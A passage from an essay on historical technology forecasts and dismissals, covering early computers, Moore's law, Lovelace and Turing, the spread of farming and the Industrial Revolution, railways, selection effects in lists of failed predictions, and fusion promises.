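In *Automatic Computation*, Swade reports that experts in Sweden and France also rejected the engine as a way to make tables. He partly blames Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer who championed Babbage in 1834. Lardner counted more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes of tables and presented the engine as the cure. He did not account for the corrections that users had been making to the best tables for decades, so Babbage's supporters ended up defending the engine for the use where it was least needed.

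Babbage was more interested in new mathematics. In 1822 he wrote that the engine would solve equations for which nobody had a method. The operator would turn the handle to work through one value after another, and when all the result wheels stood at zero, the number of turns would give a solution. Swade distinguishes between doing existing work better and doing work that nobody had done before, and Airy judged the engine only on the first.

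Airy's judgement held up for about a century. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, built three machines on Babbage's principle and sold two, one to an observatory in Albany, New York, and one to a London office that used it for actuarial tables. The machines worked, but selling two does not suggest that Airy had missed a large market.

### A few machines for a whole country

In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, was running Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where Alan Turing was designing a computer called the ACE. Darwin thought it very possible that "one machine would suffice" for all the problems the whole country brought to it. The commercial version of Turing's design sold well, and an American computer based on the same principles sold more than 400 units, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

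Lord Bowden, who had joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, went to see the Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree told him that three machines then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes Bowden's account from a lecture given in 1969. In the version in the LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree*, Hartree supposed there ought to be one in Scotland too. Both versions are recollections or retellings, but Hartree probably did say something of the kind, since Bowden adds that Hartree told the story against himself for the rest of his life.

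Hartree seems to have expected a few computers to have an enormous effect. According to the encyclopedia entry *Douglas Hartree*, he told an interviewer that the implications of the ACE were so vast that "we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". He also helped bring about LEO, the first business computer. In 1947 two managers from J. Lyons, a British catering company, visited America to look into electronic calculators for the office. According to a company diary reproduced in *Early British Computers*, Hartree heard about their enquiries and invited them to Cambridge. Lyons then developed LEO from the Cambridge machine.

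The American version of this story is about Howard Aiken, who built a series of early computers at Harvard. In various retellings, he said the United States would need two, six or ten computers. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents showing that Aiken did once say one or two would be enough, but only for a special kind of use. By 1952 Aiken was saying that people had originally thought half a dozen large machines would be enough.

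### The "five computers" quotation

The best-known dismissal of computers is "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers", which collections of bad predictions attribute to Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, and date to 1943. No source from the time supports the attribution. Watson's biographer Kevin Maney searched his speeches and papers and didn't find the line, and the IEEE Computer Society calls it "probably apocryphal". Shapiro, in *Our Daily Bleg*, could trace the wording back only to a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. The German magazine Der Spiegel had printed a looser version in 1965, in which Watson estimated American demand at five computers at most when the first commercial machines appeared in the early 1950s.

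IBM thinks the story comes from something Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders on 28 April 1953. He said that on a sales trip for one model, the IBM 701, the company had taken a paper plan of the machine to about twenty possible customers, expecting five orders, and had won eighteen. His account fits the number five and the early date in Der Spiegel, but nobody has shown how one story turned into the other.

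If IBM is right, people retelling the story turned a sales success into a failure of vision, dated it ten years too early, and applied it to the whole world market instead of one product. Even the invented forecast would have been fairly accurate for some years, since nobody sold a computer commercially until 1951. The elder Watson did underrate computers, though. His son wrote in his memoirs that his father at first expected them to have no effect on IBM's business.

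### Ken Olsen and the home computer

Ken Olsen co-founded Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the second-largest computer company in America by the late 1980s. He supposedly told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer" at home. *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (O'Toole, 2016) traces the remark to a 1984 collection of expert errors, whose source in 1982 was David Ahl, a former DEC employee. Nobody in the discussion could find a report from 1977, although many retellings cite one in Time magazine.

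Snopes argues that Olsen was rejecting only the science-fiction house in which a central computer controls the lights, heating and meals. Olsen gave much the same explanation in 2000, and added that his family had used computers at home almost from the start. He said he had once remarked that nobody who raids the refrigerator at night wants to have to report it to a machine that plans the meals.

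This explanation doesn't fit Ahl's other story. Ahl recalled proposing to DEC's operations committee that the company sell personal computers. By Ahl's account, Olsen answered that he didn't see why people would want one at home. That meeting was about a product for sale, not an automated house. Ahl had a grievance, because Olsen's lack of support ended his plan, but Olsen had a reputation to protect. Olsen probably did doubt there was a market for home computers, even if the Boston version is out of context.

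A similar remark is better documented. In 1983 Business Week quoted Olsen as saying that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business", because users wanted to share files and needed a system that several people could use at once. O'Toole found the quotation only in an online snippet and had not checked it on paper. Olsen was right about what users wanted, but he did not expect engineers to meet that need by networking personal computers.

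Lists of failed predictions hide these differences. The University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers* opens with five entries, none of which is a well-documented dismissal by a named expert. Four are the Watson line, Olsen's disputed remark, and scornful comments from an editor and an engineer whom the list does not name. The fifth is a 1949 Popular Mechanics forecast that computers might shrink from 30 tons to 1.5, which was optimistic at the time but proved too cautious. Shapiro also calls Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody "undoubtedly apocryphal".

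Counting the entries on such a list will therefore overestimate how often eminent people dismissed computers. Without the invented entries, the argument from past dismissals still has some support, since Darwin and probably Hartree did make the mistake that people attribute to Watson. But the remaining cases are a few British scientists underestimating the demand for calculation, which is a narrower error than the head of IBM failing to see the point of his own industry.

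### Why the estimates of demand failed

Darwin and Hartree seem to have counted the calculations that people were already doing and asked how many machines would be needed to do them. On that basis their answers were about right. The IBM 701 averaged 14,000 operations a second on a typical problem, according to a press release quoted in History of Information's *IBM Installs its First Stored Program Electronic Computer, the 701*. If a clerk with a desk calculator managed one operation every ten seconds, a single 701 could do the arithmetic of 140,000 clerks, which was probably enough to cover the work of everyone in Britain who calculated for a living.

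People who dismissed computers wrongly assumed that the amount of calculation would stay fixed as its price collapsed. The table below compares a clerk, an IBM 701 rented at the middle of IBM's range of monthly rates, and a cheap modern laptop, each working forty hours a week. The figures for the clerk and the laptop are round assumptions, and the prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| | Price and speed | Cost of a million operations | Cost of a job needing ten million |
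|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, about 1950 | $1.50 an hour, one operation per ten seconds | $4,200 | $42,000 |
| IBM 701, 1953 | $15,000 a month, 14,000 operations a second | $1.70 | $17 |
| Laptop today | $500 over three years, ten billion operations a second | $0.000000002 | $0.00000002 |

Suppose the job in the last column is worth $100 to somebody. In 1950 nobody would have paid clerks $42,000 to do it, so it would not have appeared in any survey of the country's calculations. At $17 it is worth doing. Each fall in price makes more such jobs worthwhile, and a forecaster who counts only existing work misses them. The cost of an operation fell by a factor of nearly 800 million from the 701 to the laptop.

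A cheaper Difference Engine would only have produced more tables, whereas a programmable computer can do a different kind of work whenever someone writes a new program. Much of the work that computers took on was not calculation in the old sense. IBM's RAMAC, announced in 1956 and rented for $3,200 a month, stored a company's accounts on magnetic disks so that clerks could update every affected record straight after a transaction. IBM had built more than a thousand of them by 1961, eight years after Watson Jr. told shareholders about his eighteen orders.

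Some of these uses were foreseeable. In 1945, a year before Darwin's estimate, Turing gave Darwin's laboratory a report proposing the ACE. Grace's Guide lists the uses Turing expected for it, which included clerical work, logical problems and weather forecasting as well as calculations for scientists. He thought, however, that office work would involve too much feeding of data in and out, a problem the RAMAC's disks later eased. Darwin could have seen that one machine might be too few by considering more uses for it, without any new discovery.

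### Moore's forecast

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published one of the most successful technology forecasts. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* predicted that by 1975 manufacturers might put 65,000 components on a single silicon chip. Chips at the time had about 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015).

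The Computer History Museum's *1965* explains that Moore drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. The line showed the number of components on a chip doubling every year. Ten more doublings would take that number from 64 to 65,536 (64 × 2¹⁰).

Moore was counting the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, not the most that anyone could fit. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of making and packaging it. But each extra component also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. As manufacturing improved, the number of components at which that happened increased. Companies therefore had a financial reason to keep adding components, which extrapolating the trend alone would not have shown.

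Moore was also careful about how far ahead he looked. In the passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)*, he expects the rate to continue over the short term. He calls the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but sees no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. In 1975 he reported that the industry had kept up with his projection, and he lowered his forecast to one doubling every two years.

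Five data points are weak evidence for a thousandfold increase, and Moore had some luck. If the doubling time had been fourteen months instead of twelve, chips would have reached only about 23,000 components by 1975. He also worked in the industry he was forecasting and later co-founded Intel, so he could help make the forecast come true. Still, his method was sounder than Henry Adams's extrapolation from coal to human thought. Moore forecast the same quantity he had measured, looked only ten years ahead, and could explain why it should keep growing.

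In the same article, Moore predicted that cheap chips would lead to home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer", along with automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. He gave no dates, but he predicted the home computer twelve years before Olsen supposedly dismissed it.

In *Not even wrong*, Evans argues that dismissing a new technology as a toy is as uninformative as replying that people always say that. Both claims need a theory of why the technology will or won't improve. He compares the Wright Flyer with the Bell Rocket Belt, which carried a person for 21 seconds and burned almost a litre of fuel a second. A half-hour flight would have taken nearly two tonnes of fuel, and engineers in 1962 could already see that nothing would fix this. The personal computer could improve in stages, from hobbyist use to spreadsheets to web browsers, and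 each stage was useful enough to pay for itself. Evans also warns that a technology can stop improving before it reaches its goal, as he thought might have happened to self-driving cars.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace thought there were limits to what a computer could ever do, however cheap it became. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, Babbage's design for a general-purpose machine that would take its instructions from punched cards. She was one of its greatest admirers and suggested that it might compose elaborate music, but she warned readers against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

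Turing's 1950 article "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" answered Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Turing agreed with Hartree that her remark did not rule out a machine that could learn, and thought that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect one. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any such computer can originate something, a big and fast enough Analytical Engine can too. This shows that Lovelace could not settle the question by examining the Engine's mechanism, but it doesn't show that any computer can originate something.

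Turing then considered the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how people could be certain that their own original work had not grown out of what they were taught, or come from following well-known principles. An objection to machines on these grounds would also apply to people.

Turing thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency", and admitted that this was largely because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He attributed the opposite view to a mistaken assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Babbage's engine was an earlier counterexample. Swade describes how Babbage saw that gearing together wheels from different columns would produce series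 of numbers by a clear rule, but then had to work out what general law they followed.

Turing's reply that machines often surprised him refutes the idea that programmers must know everything their programs will produce. It is a weaker defence of machine originality, because dice also surprise the people who throw them. Turing expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act by the surprised person. He answered that being surprised by another person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

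Turing's discussion of learning answers Lovelace's objection more directly. In a 1947 lecture he said that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience", and in 1950 he proposed building a simple machine like a child's mind and then teaching it. He wrote that its teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. He compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea from outside sets off a few others and then the process dies away. He asked whether someone could make a machine in which one idea would keep setting off more.

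Lovelace's sentence can be true of a learning machine without limiting what the machine achieves. A programmer can order a computer to learn without knowing how to order it to do what it eventually learns. In 1959 the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who wrote its program.

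## Agriculture and the Industrial Revolution

People set out to build the aeroplane, the atomic bomb, the moon rocket and the computer, so doubters could name in advance the event that would prove them wrong. Nobody set out to build an agricultural or industrial society, yet farming and industry changed human life more than any of those machines did. Of the four kinds of dismissal, only the claim that a technology will have little effect fits farming and industry well. Nobody had much reason to call sowing grain or burning coal impossible, because people did both for a long time before either had much effect.

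Farming is thousands of years older than writing, so no forecast of it survives, and any account of foragers dismissing it is invented. People living through the Industrial Revolution, however, left records of it in books, newspapers and parliamentary hearings.

### The slow start of farming

People took up farming independently in at least six to ten places after the last ice age, according to *Spread of the cycles*. In southwest Asia they domesticated barley and two kinds of wheat, emmer and einkorn. Wild cereal ears shatter when ripe, which sows the next generation but leaves less to harvest, while domesticated ears hold their grain until someone threshes them. Archaeologists can therefore track domestication by counting the two kinds of ear in ancient remains.

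On that evidence, domestication took a very long time. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* reports larger grains, a probable sign of cultivation, at many sites from 9700 to 8700 BCE. Ears that hold their grain became dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* says the process took three to four thousand years for wheat and barley and some millennia for Chinese rice, and notes that Africa has no comparable sequence of finds. Some researchers disagree. *When half is more than the whole* warns against inferring a slow process directly from the changing proportions of the two kinds of ear.

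If the slow reading is right, the share of grain-holding ears rose from almost none to almost all over three thousand years, or about 120 human generations. That is an average increase of less than one percentage point per generation, too slow for any farmer to notice.

### Health and hours of work

The first farmers were often in worse health than foragers. In the 1980s researchers linked the start of farming with shorter adults and more bone disease, and *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies have confirmed the fall in height, with a few exceptions. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines the skeletons of 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe and describes stunted growth followed by a gradual recovery over six thousand years. Other regions show smaller changes, and *Multiproxy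 bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* calls the overall picture a mosaic.

Bad health does not prove that farming was an inefficient way to get food. The economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that the first farmers may have been ill because they lived close to one another and to their animals. To test efficiency separately, Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated how many calories an hour of work produced. He used figures for recent foragers and for recent farmers who work by hand where land is fairly plentiful, and left out anyone with motors or guns. For crops he calculated

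calories per hour = Kfcμ ÷ H(p + s(1 + δd))

- K is the weight of grain that H hours of fieldwork produce.
- f is the share of it that people can eat, and c is the calories in each kilogram.
- p is the time spent on processing, such as husking and grinding, for each hour of fieldwork.
- s is the whole harvest divided by what remains after storage losses and next year's seed.
- μ reduces the return to allow for bad years, and δ is the yearly cost of waiting d years between the work and the meal.

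Counting only fieldwork overstates the return from farming. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour in the field yields a kilogram of grain, 70% of it edible, at 3,300 kilocalories per kilogram. The return is then 2,310 kilocalories per hour of fieldwork. If processing takes as long as the fieldwork (p = 1) and a fifth of the harvest goes to pests and seed (s = 1.25), the return falls to 2,310 ÷ 2.25, or about 1,030 kilocalories per hour of work, before any allowance for risk or delay.

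Bowles's averages were 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work for crops and 1,662 for wild foods, so farming returned 63% as much as foraging. A household that needed 10,000 kilocalories a day would have worked about six hours as foragers and more than nine and a half as farmers. Allowing for risk and delay lowers the 63% to 58 or 59%.

These figures are uncertain because nobody can time the first farmers, and recent farmers may not represent them well. Most of the known biases make farming look too good. Modern crops have had thousands of years of improvement, and 76% of a modern einkorn harvest is edible, compared with 46% of a wild one. Recent farmers have metal tools, and farming societies long ago pushed foragers off the richest land. However, early farmers could spread out more, which would have raised their returns, so Bowles increased the crop figures by 7.9%. The forager sample is also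 tiny. One statistical test gives less than a 0.5% chance of so large a gap if there were no real difference, but another gives nearly 8%. The estimate is good evidence against the idea that farming was plainly a better living from the start, but much weaker evidence for the exact ratio.

### A forager's forecast

In a thought experiment, a forager's band has begun to scatter barley on a riverbank, and someone asks her how important sowing will become. She has noticed that an hour spent on barley brings in about three-fifths as much food as an hour of foraging, so she would probably answer that sowing is a poor sort of foraging, worth doing only when better food runs short.

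She would be right about her own choices. Bowles explains that a forager who farms a little gives up her least productive hours of foraging, not average ones. If her best foods return 3,000 kilocalories an hour and her worst 700, then farming barley at 1,041 is better than gathering the worst foods but worse than gathering the best. She would stop there, since each further hour of farming would replace better foraging. Some groups mixed the two for long periods, and *Spread of the cycles* mentions others that went back from farming to foraging.

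To foresee that farming would spread, an observer would have had to measure more than the food it produced per hour of work. Farming produced more food per acre, even where it produced less per hour. Bowles suggests that settled mothers could raise more children, and that farmers who had stores to protect may have armed themselves and displaced their neighbours. Either process could spread farming without making anyone's life easier, but neither would have been easy to notice. For example, a band of a hundred people growing by 0.1% a year gains only two or three people in a generation, but grows nearly 150-fold in five thousand years.

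Even a forager who worked all this out could not have deduced that cities or writing would follow. She could judge accurately from her first returns what farming was worth to her, but she could learn almost nothing from them about how it would change the world.

### The classical economists' ceiling

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading British economists from 1776 to the 1820s, all forecast that growth must eventually stop. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Wrigley sets out their reasoning and argues that it described the world before the Industrial Revolution very well.

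Wrigley calls that world an organic economy, because nearly everything people made came from plants and animals. Wool needed pasture, and smelting iron took charcoal, which came from forests. Because the supply of land couldn't grow with labour and capital, all trades competed for the same acres. As an economy expanded, farmers had to take in poorer soil or work the good soil harder, and each extra worker added less. Wages and profits would then fall until growth stopped, which better methods could delay but not prevent. Smith described a country that had reached its "full complement of riches", where wages would barely keep the number of labourers steady. Ricardo blamed "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land".

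Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, write a simple version of the argument as an equation for the wage:

W = (1 − α) A (Z/L)^α

Here A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers and α measures how much production depends on land. If L doubles and nothing else changes, the wage falls by a factor of 2^α. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites an estimate that corresponds to an α of about 0.7, so doubling the population would cut wages by 38%. Productivity would have to rise by 62% to offset that, which would take about 245 years at the rate of about 2% a decade that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England between 1600 and 1800. In Smith's lifetime the population began to grow at a rate that would double it in about 60 years. These figures come from different models, so the calculation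 is rough, but it shows that the economists had good reason to be gloomy.

Coal broke the limit because its energy was stored by plants long ago, so using it takes up almost no land. Britain mined about 15 million tons a year around 1800. An acre of managed woodland yields roughly as much heat each year as a ton of coal, so replacing that coal with wood would have taken about 15 million acres, two-fifths of England and Wales. In the equation, this is a fall in α. If α drops from 0.7 to 0.2, doubling the population cuts wages by only 13%. Bouscasse and colleagues think land's falling importance explains much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution.

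England had long used coal by the time Smith wrote. According to *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood there in the early seventeenth century, mainly as a source of heat, and its use grew by about 1.7% a year from 1560 to 1800, a nearly sixtyfold increase. Smith had known James Watt at the University of Glasgow, and Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use in 1776, the year Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*.

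The economists treated one premise, that land limits energy, as permanent while it was ceasing to be true around them. Clarke's two classes of failure fit this error badly, because the economists followed their argument to a grim conclusion and were not missing an enabling discovery like fission. Wrigley thinks the real puzzle of the Industrial Revolution is why growth did not stop, as it always had before.

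### Condorcet against Malthus

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary politician, wrote a history of human progress while hiding from arrest in 1793 and 1794. He ended it with a forecast that smaller plots of land would feed more people, better machines would save labour, and human life would grow longer without any fixed limit. He saw that population might one day outrun food, but he thought that day was far off and that by then people would choose to have fewer children.

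Malthus named Condorcet in the full title of his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) and set out to refute him. Malthus supposed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows at best by the same amount every 25 years. After 225 years, the population would be 512 times its original size, with enough food for ten times the original number.

Condorcet's predictions about food, lifespan and family size were much more accurate than Malthus's. But he based them on the general growth of knowledge, not on coal or steam, and the same reasoning led him to expect war and inequality between nations to disappear. A careful reader in 1798 would have found Malthus's case stronger, because Malthus could cite the history of every earlier society.

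### What there was to see before 1830

Total output grew quickly enough for anyone to notice in the new mills and crowded towns. By Crafts's figures, it rose 1.2% a year from 1770 to 1800 and 1.6% a year from 1800 to 1830, more than doubling in sixty years. But the number of workers grew almost as fast, so the gain per worker was small, as Crafts's index figures show. An economist of the time would have taken the rising population for the familiar phase before the ceiling.

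| Year | Output per worker | Real earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1780 | 104.0 | 105.2 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 |

Historians once thought that growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster. An influential 1962 estimate put growth in output per worker at 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, about four times the rate Crafts now gives.

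*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) fitted trends to yearly estimates of output per person that begin in 1270. It found growth of 0.27% a year from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% afterwards. Over a working life of forty years, the lower rate adds 11% to a person's income and the higher rate adds 51%. Nobody at the time had these figures, and bad harvests and other shocks would have hidden the lower rate even from someone who did. Over the six centuries, the typical yearly shock in the paper's model is about 5.5%, twenty times the growth trend in Adam Smith's time.

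Good records might even have misled a forecaster in 1780. Crafts and Mills find that output per person grew by 0.84% a year between 1663 and 1707, then by less than a third of that rate. With perfect statistics, he would have seen growth slow after an early burst, as the theory of the ceiling predicts.

The best sign that the ceiling had gone was that wages did not fall when population growth sped up. Growth rose from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts calculates that in earlier times the extra people would have pushed wages down by about 25%, but real earnings rose by 11.6%. A person can recognize that small rise as a major success only by comparing it with what would otherwise have happened, which requires a model of the economy that was disappearing.

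Steam power added little to productivity growth for decades. Crafts estimates that it added about 0.02 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, a century after Watt's 1769 patent. Early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to be worth installing in most places, and high-pressure engines spread widely only after 1850. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13.4% of workers.

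Some people felt the change much sooner, but their early experience could mislead them about its later effects. When machines began to spin cotton thread cheaply, hand-loom weavers had more thread to weave and could charge more. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805, and a weaver who judged mechanisation by his own experience would then have welcomed more of it. But power looms took over the weaving as well, and by 1830 hand-loom weavers were earning 75 pence again.

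### What critics said about railways

The most quotable dismissals of the period were about railways, but some of the best-known are doubtful. Dionysius Lardner, the lecturer who promoted Babbage's engine, supposedly said that passengers on fast trains would die of asphyxia. The motoring site Hooniverse says that there is no record of him holding this opinion. Legends of America's *Railroad Quips, Quotes & Jokes* prints the line under Lardner's name but describes him as an American journalist born in 1842, more than a decade after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened. Lardner is also said to have proved that no steamship could cross the Atlantic just before one did, a claim discussed in an old Scientific American article, *Scientific Men Misrepresented*. According to University of Houston (1994), the first American edition of his lectures on the steam engine gives one sentence to the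 steam carriage built by the engineer Richard Trevithick, which looks more like indifference than disbelief.

A writer in the *Quarterly Review* of March 1825 did write that people would as soon let themselves be "fired off upon one of Congreve's ricochet rockets" as ride behind a steam engine at eighteen or twenty miles an hour. Adams quotes the passage at length in *Notes on Railroad Accidents* and adds context that collections of bad predictions leave out. He explains that the article was intelligent and favoured railways, and that the writer was trying to separate his own sober hopes from those of enthusiasts. An 1890 newspaper piece, *Present Railroad Speed and Old Ideas*, also calls the article appreciative.

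Adams, who had been a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts, thought the objection reasonable because nobody had a good way to stop a train at that speed. Brakes improved little until about 1870. In English trials in 1875, a train of thirteen carriages travelling at 45 miles an hour needed half a mile to stop. The reviewer was right that the trains were dangerous, but people rode them anyway. At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830, a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson, and another carried him seventeen miles in twenty-five minutes, or about 41 miles an hour.

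Engineers were cautious too, sometimes for tactical reasons. George Stephenson, who planned the line, told a dinner party in 1844 that its directors had begged him not to mention speeds above ten miles an hour to Parliament. He spoke of fifteen, and some committee members asked whether he was mad. *The Railway Wonders of Last Year* repeats the story, which rests on Stephenson's memory of events nearly twenty years earlier. It also quotes his colleague Nicholas Wood, who publicly disowned the "ridiculous expectations" of railway enthusiasts. Wood knew locomotives as well as almost anyone, so he is a better example than the reviewer of an insider underrating his own field.

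Wood was one of the judges at the Rainhill trials of October 1829, where the directors tested rival locomotives. One reached 32 miles an hour. That December, The Spectator printed an account that said the trials proved "beyond cavil or dispute" that trains could travel at least twice as fast as the best mail coach. The argument about speed lasted only a few years, because anyone could time a train. Some doubts about the business lasted longer. In 1836 The Spectator recalled an elaborate *Quarterly Review* article, published after the line had opened, that used statistics and mechanics to argue against its prospects.

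### A change without an arrival date

No comparable trial could have shown Ricardo that the ceiling had gone. He died in 1823, and Crafts and Mills date the last and largest rise in trend growth to 1822. They chose that year partly by looking at the graph, and historians with the full record still disagree about when the change began. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to 1600, while Crafts dates the steam age to after 1830. If someone had asked in 1760 when the Industrial Revolution would arrive, there would have been no single right answer. Wrigley remarks that a man in the street in the 1790s knew about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear he was living through another.

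The sight of an aeroplane exposed Newcomb's error about flight, but no single event could have exposed the errors of the forager in the thought experiment or the classical economists. They judged a new way of living by what mattered in the old one, which was hours of work for the forager and pressure on land for the economists. They judged it well by those measures, but missed how much would build up over periods longer than their lifetimes. If AI also changes the economy gradually, as some economists expect, a sceptic could remain reasonable for decades while being wrong about where it leads.

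The small early gains from farming and industry support the argument from past dismissals less than they may seem to. Such gains can precede an enormous transformation, but people also see them when nothing much is going to happen. Farming and industry are famous because they became enormous, so choosing them as examples introduces a selection effect. The same problem affects attempts to treat each era as a growth mode, a long period of roughly steady doubling, and predict the next one. An Englishman in 1707 who extended the growth of the previous forty years would have expected his great-grandchildren to be more than twice as rich as him, but growth did not return to that pace until the 1820s.

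## Failed promises and the scoring of old forecasts

Every technology described so far eventually arrived, and hardly anyone collects the remarks of scientists who dismissed machines that never worked. An example with invented numbers shows how much this selection effect can mislead.

### What a dismissal is worth

Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies, and 20 of them arrive within fifty years. Sceptics dismiss 14 of the 20 that arrive and 72 of the 80 that don't.

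| | Arrive | Don't arrive | Total | Share that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 14 | 72 | 86 | 16% |
| Not dismissed | 6 | 8 | 14 | 43% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

Of the 86 technologies that sceptics dismissed, only 14 (16%) arrived, so the sceptics were right about five times in six. A book of famous mistakes would include only those 14. Its readers would correctly learn that sceptics had dismissed 70% of the technologies that arrived, but they might conclude that a dismissal means nothing because they wouldn't see the other 72.

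Winning most of those bets doesn't make the sceptics good judges, because most proposals fail anyway. Someone who knew only that 20 proposals in 100 succeed would start at 20%, and a dismissal should lower that figure only to 16%. A dismissal is informative when sceptics dismiss failures more often than they dismiss successes:

odds after a dismissal = odds before × (share of successes dismissed ÷ share of failures dismissed)

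In the example this is 0.25 × (0.70 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.19, which is a 16% chance of success. If sceptics dismissed nine proposals in ten regardless of merit, 80% of their dismissals would be right, but a dismissal would carry no information. If the sceptics had dismissed only 4 of the 20 successes, a dismissal would cut the chance of success to about 5%.

The number of stories in the book is, by itself, weak evidence of how often dismissed technologies arrive. If inventors had proposed 1,000 technologies, with the same 20 successes, and sceptics had dismissed 882 of the 980 failures, the book would contain the same 14 stories. But only 1.6% of the dismissed technologies would have arrived. Nobody can fill in the column of failures, because nobody has a complete list of proposed technologies.

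### Looking backwards from the breakthrough

Forecasts of timing suffer from the same selection effect. In the die-rolling example, a breakthrough has a 2% chance of happening each year, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose stated odds match how often things happen, says "fifty years" every year until it happens. A historian who starts from such breakthroughs and looks up the last forecast before each one will think the forecasters were incompetent, although none of them made a mistake.

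A fair test starts with a set of forecasts and then checks when each technology arrived. Of 100 technologies for which "fifty years" is a good forecast, about 18 should arrive within ten years and 64 within fifty, and 13 should still not have arrived after a century. If 40 arrived in the first decade, that would be good evidence that the forecasters were too pessimistic.

This defence fails if the forecaster ignored mounting evidence. Past rolls of a die don't help predict the next one, but a research project usually makes visible progress. The discovery of fission, for example, should have changed any physicist's estimate of when an atomic bomb would be built. A forecast of decades therefore counts against an expert only if he could have known something that should have shortened it. Newcomb could have read Chanute's figures for engines, but Wilbur Wright had nothing comparable in August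 1901, before he had measured his own wing surfaces.

### Promises that fell short

A list of failed promises is as hand-picked as a list of failed dismissals, so it can't show how often enthusiasts are wrong. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that nobody commutes by helicopter or lives in an underwater city, but that the success of wireless telephones surprised even some of their promoters. Failed promises are more useful as evidence of what stops a technology.

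In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Five years later Clarke imagined huge factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Both dates passed without a fusion power station. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky lists the factories among Clarke's misses in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

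Physicists had excellent evidence that fusion was possible, since it powers the stars and had already powered a hydrogen bomb. But a reactor had to keep fuel at around a hundred million degrees from cooling or escaping, and the hot gas leaked out of magnetic fields in ways that early designers had not foreseen. Money also ran short. In 1976 American planners drew up several budgets for fusion and did not expect the smallest ever to produce a reactor. Government spending later fell below even that level.

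In December 2022, 67 years after Bhabha's forecast, an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. If Bhabha's two decades had been a calibrated average wait, with a 5% chance of success each year, the chance of waiting 67 years or more would have been about 3%, so he was probably overconfident rather than unlucky.

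Lewis Strauss, the banker to whom Szilard had confided his doubts about nuclear profits, was chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission by 1954. That September he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He didn't say how anyone would generate it. His son later said that he had meant fusion, which the commission was then studying in secret. But when an interviewer asked him a few days after the speech about commercial power from atomic piles (fission reactors), Strauss repeated the phrase and compared such power to unmetered water. He probably meant nuclear power in general.

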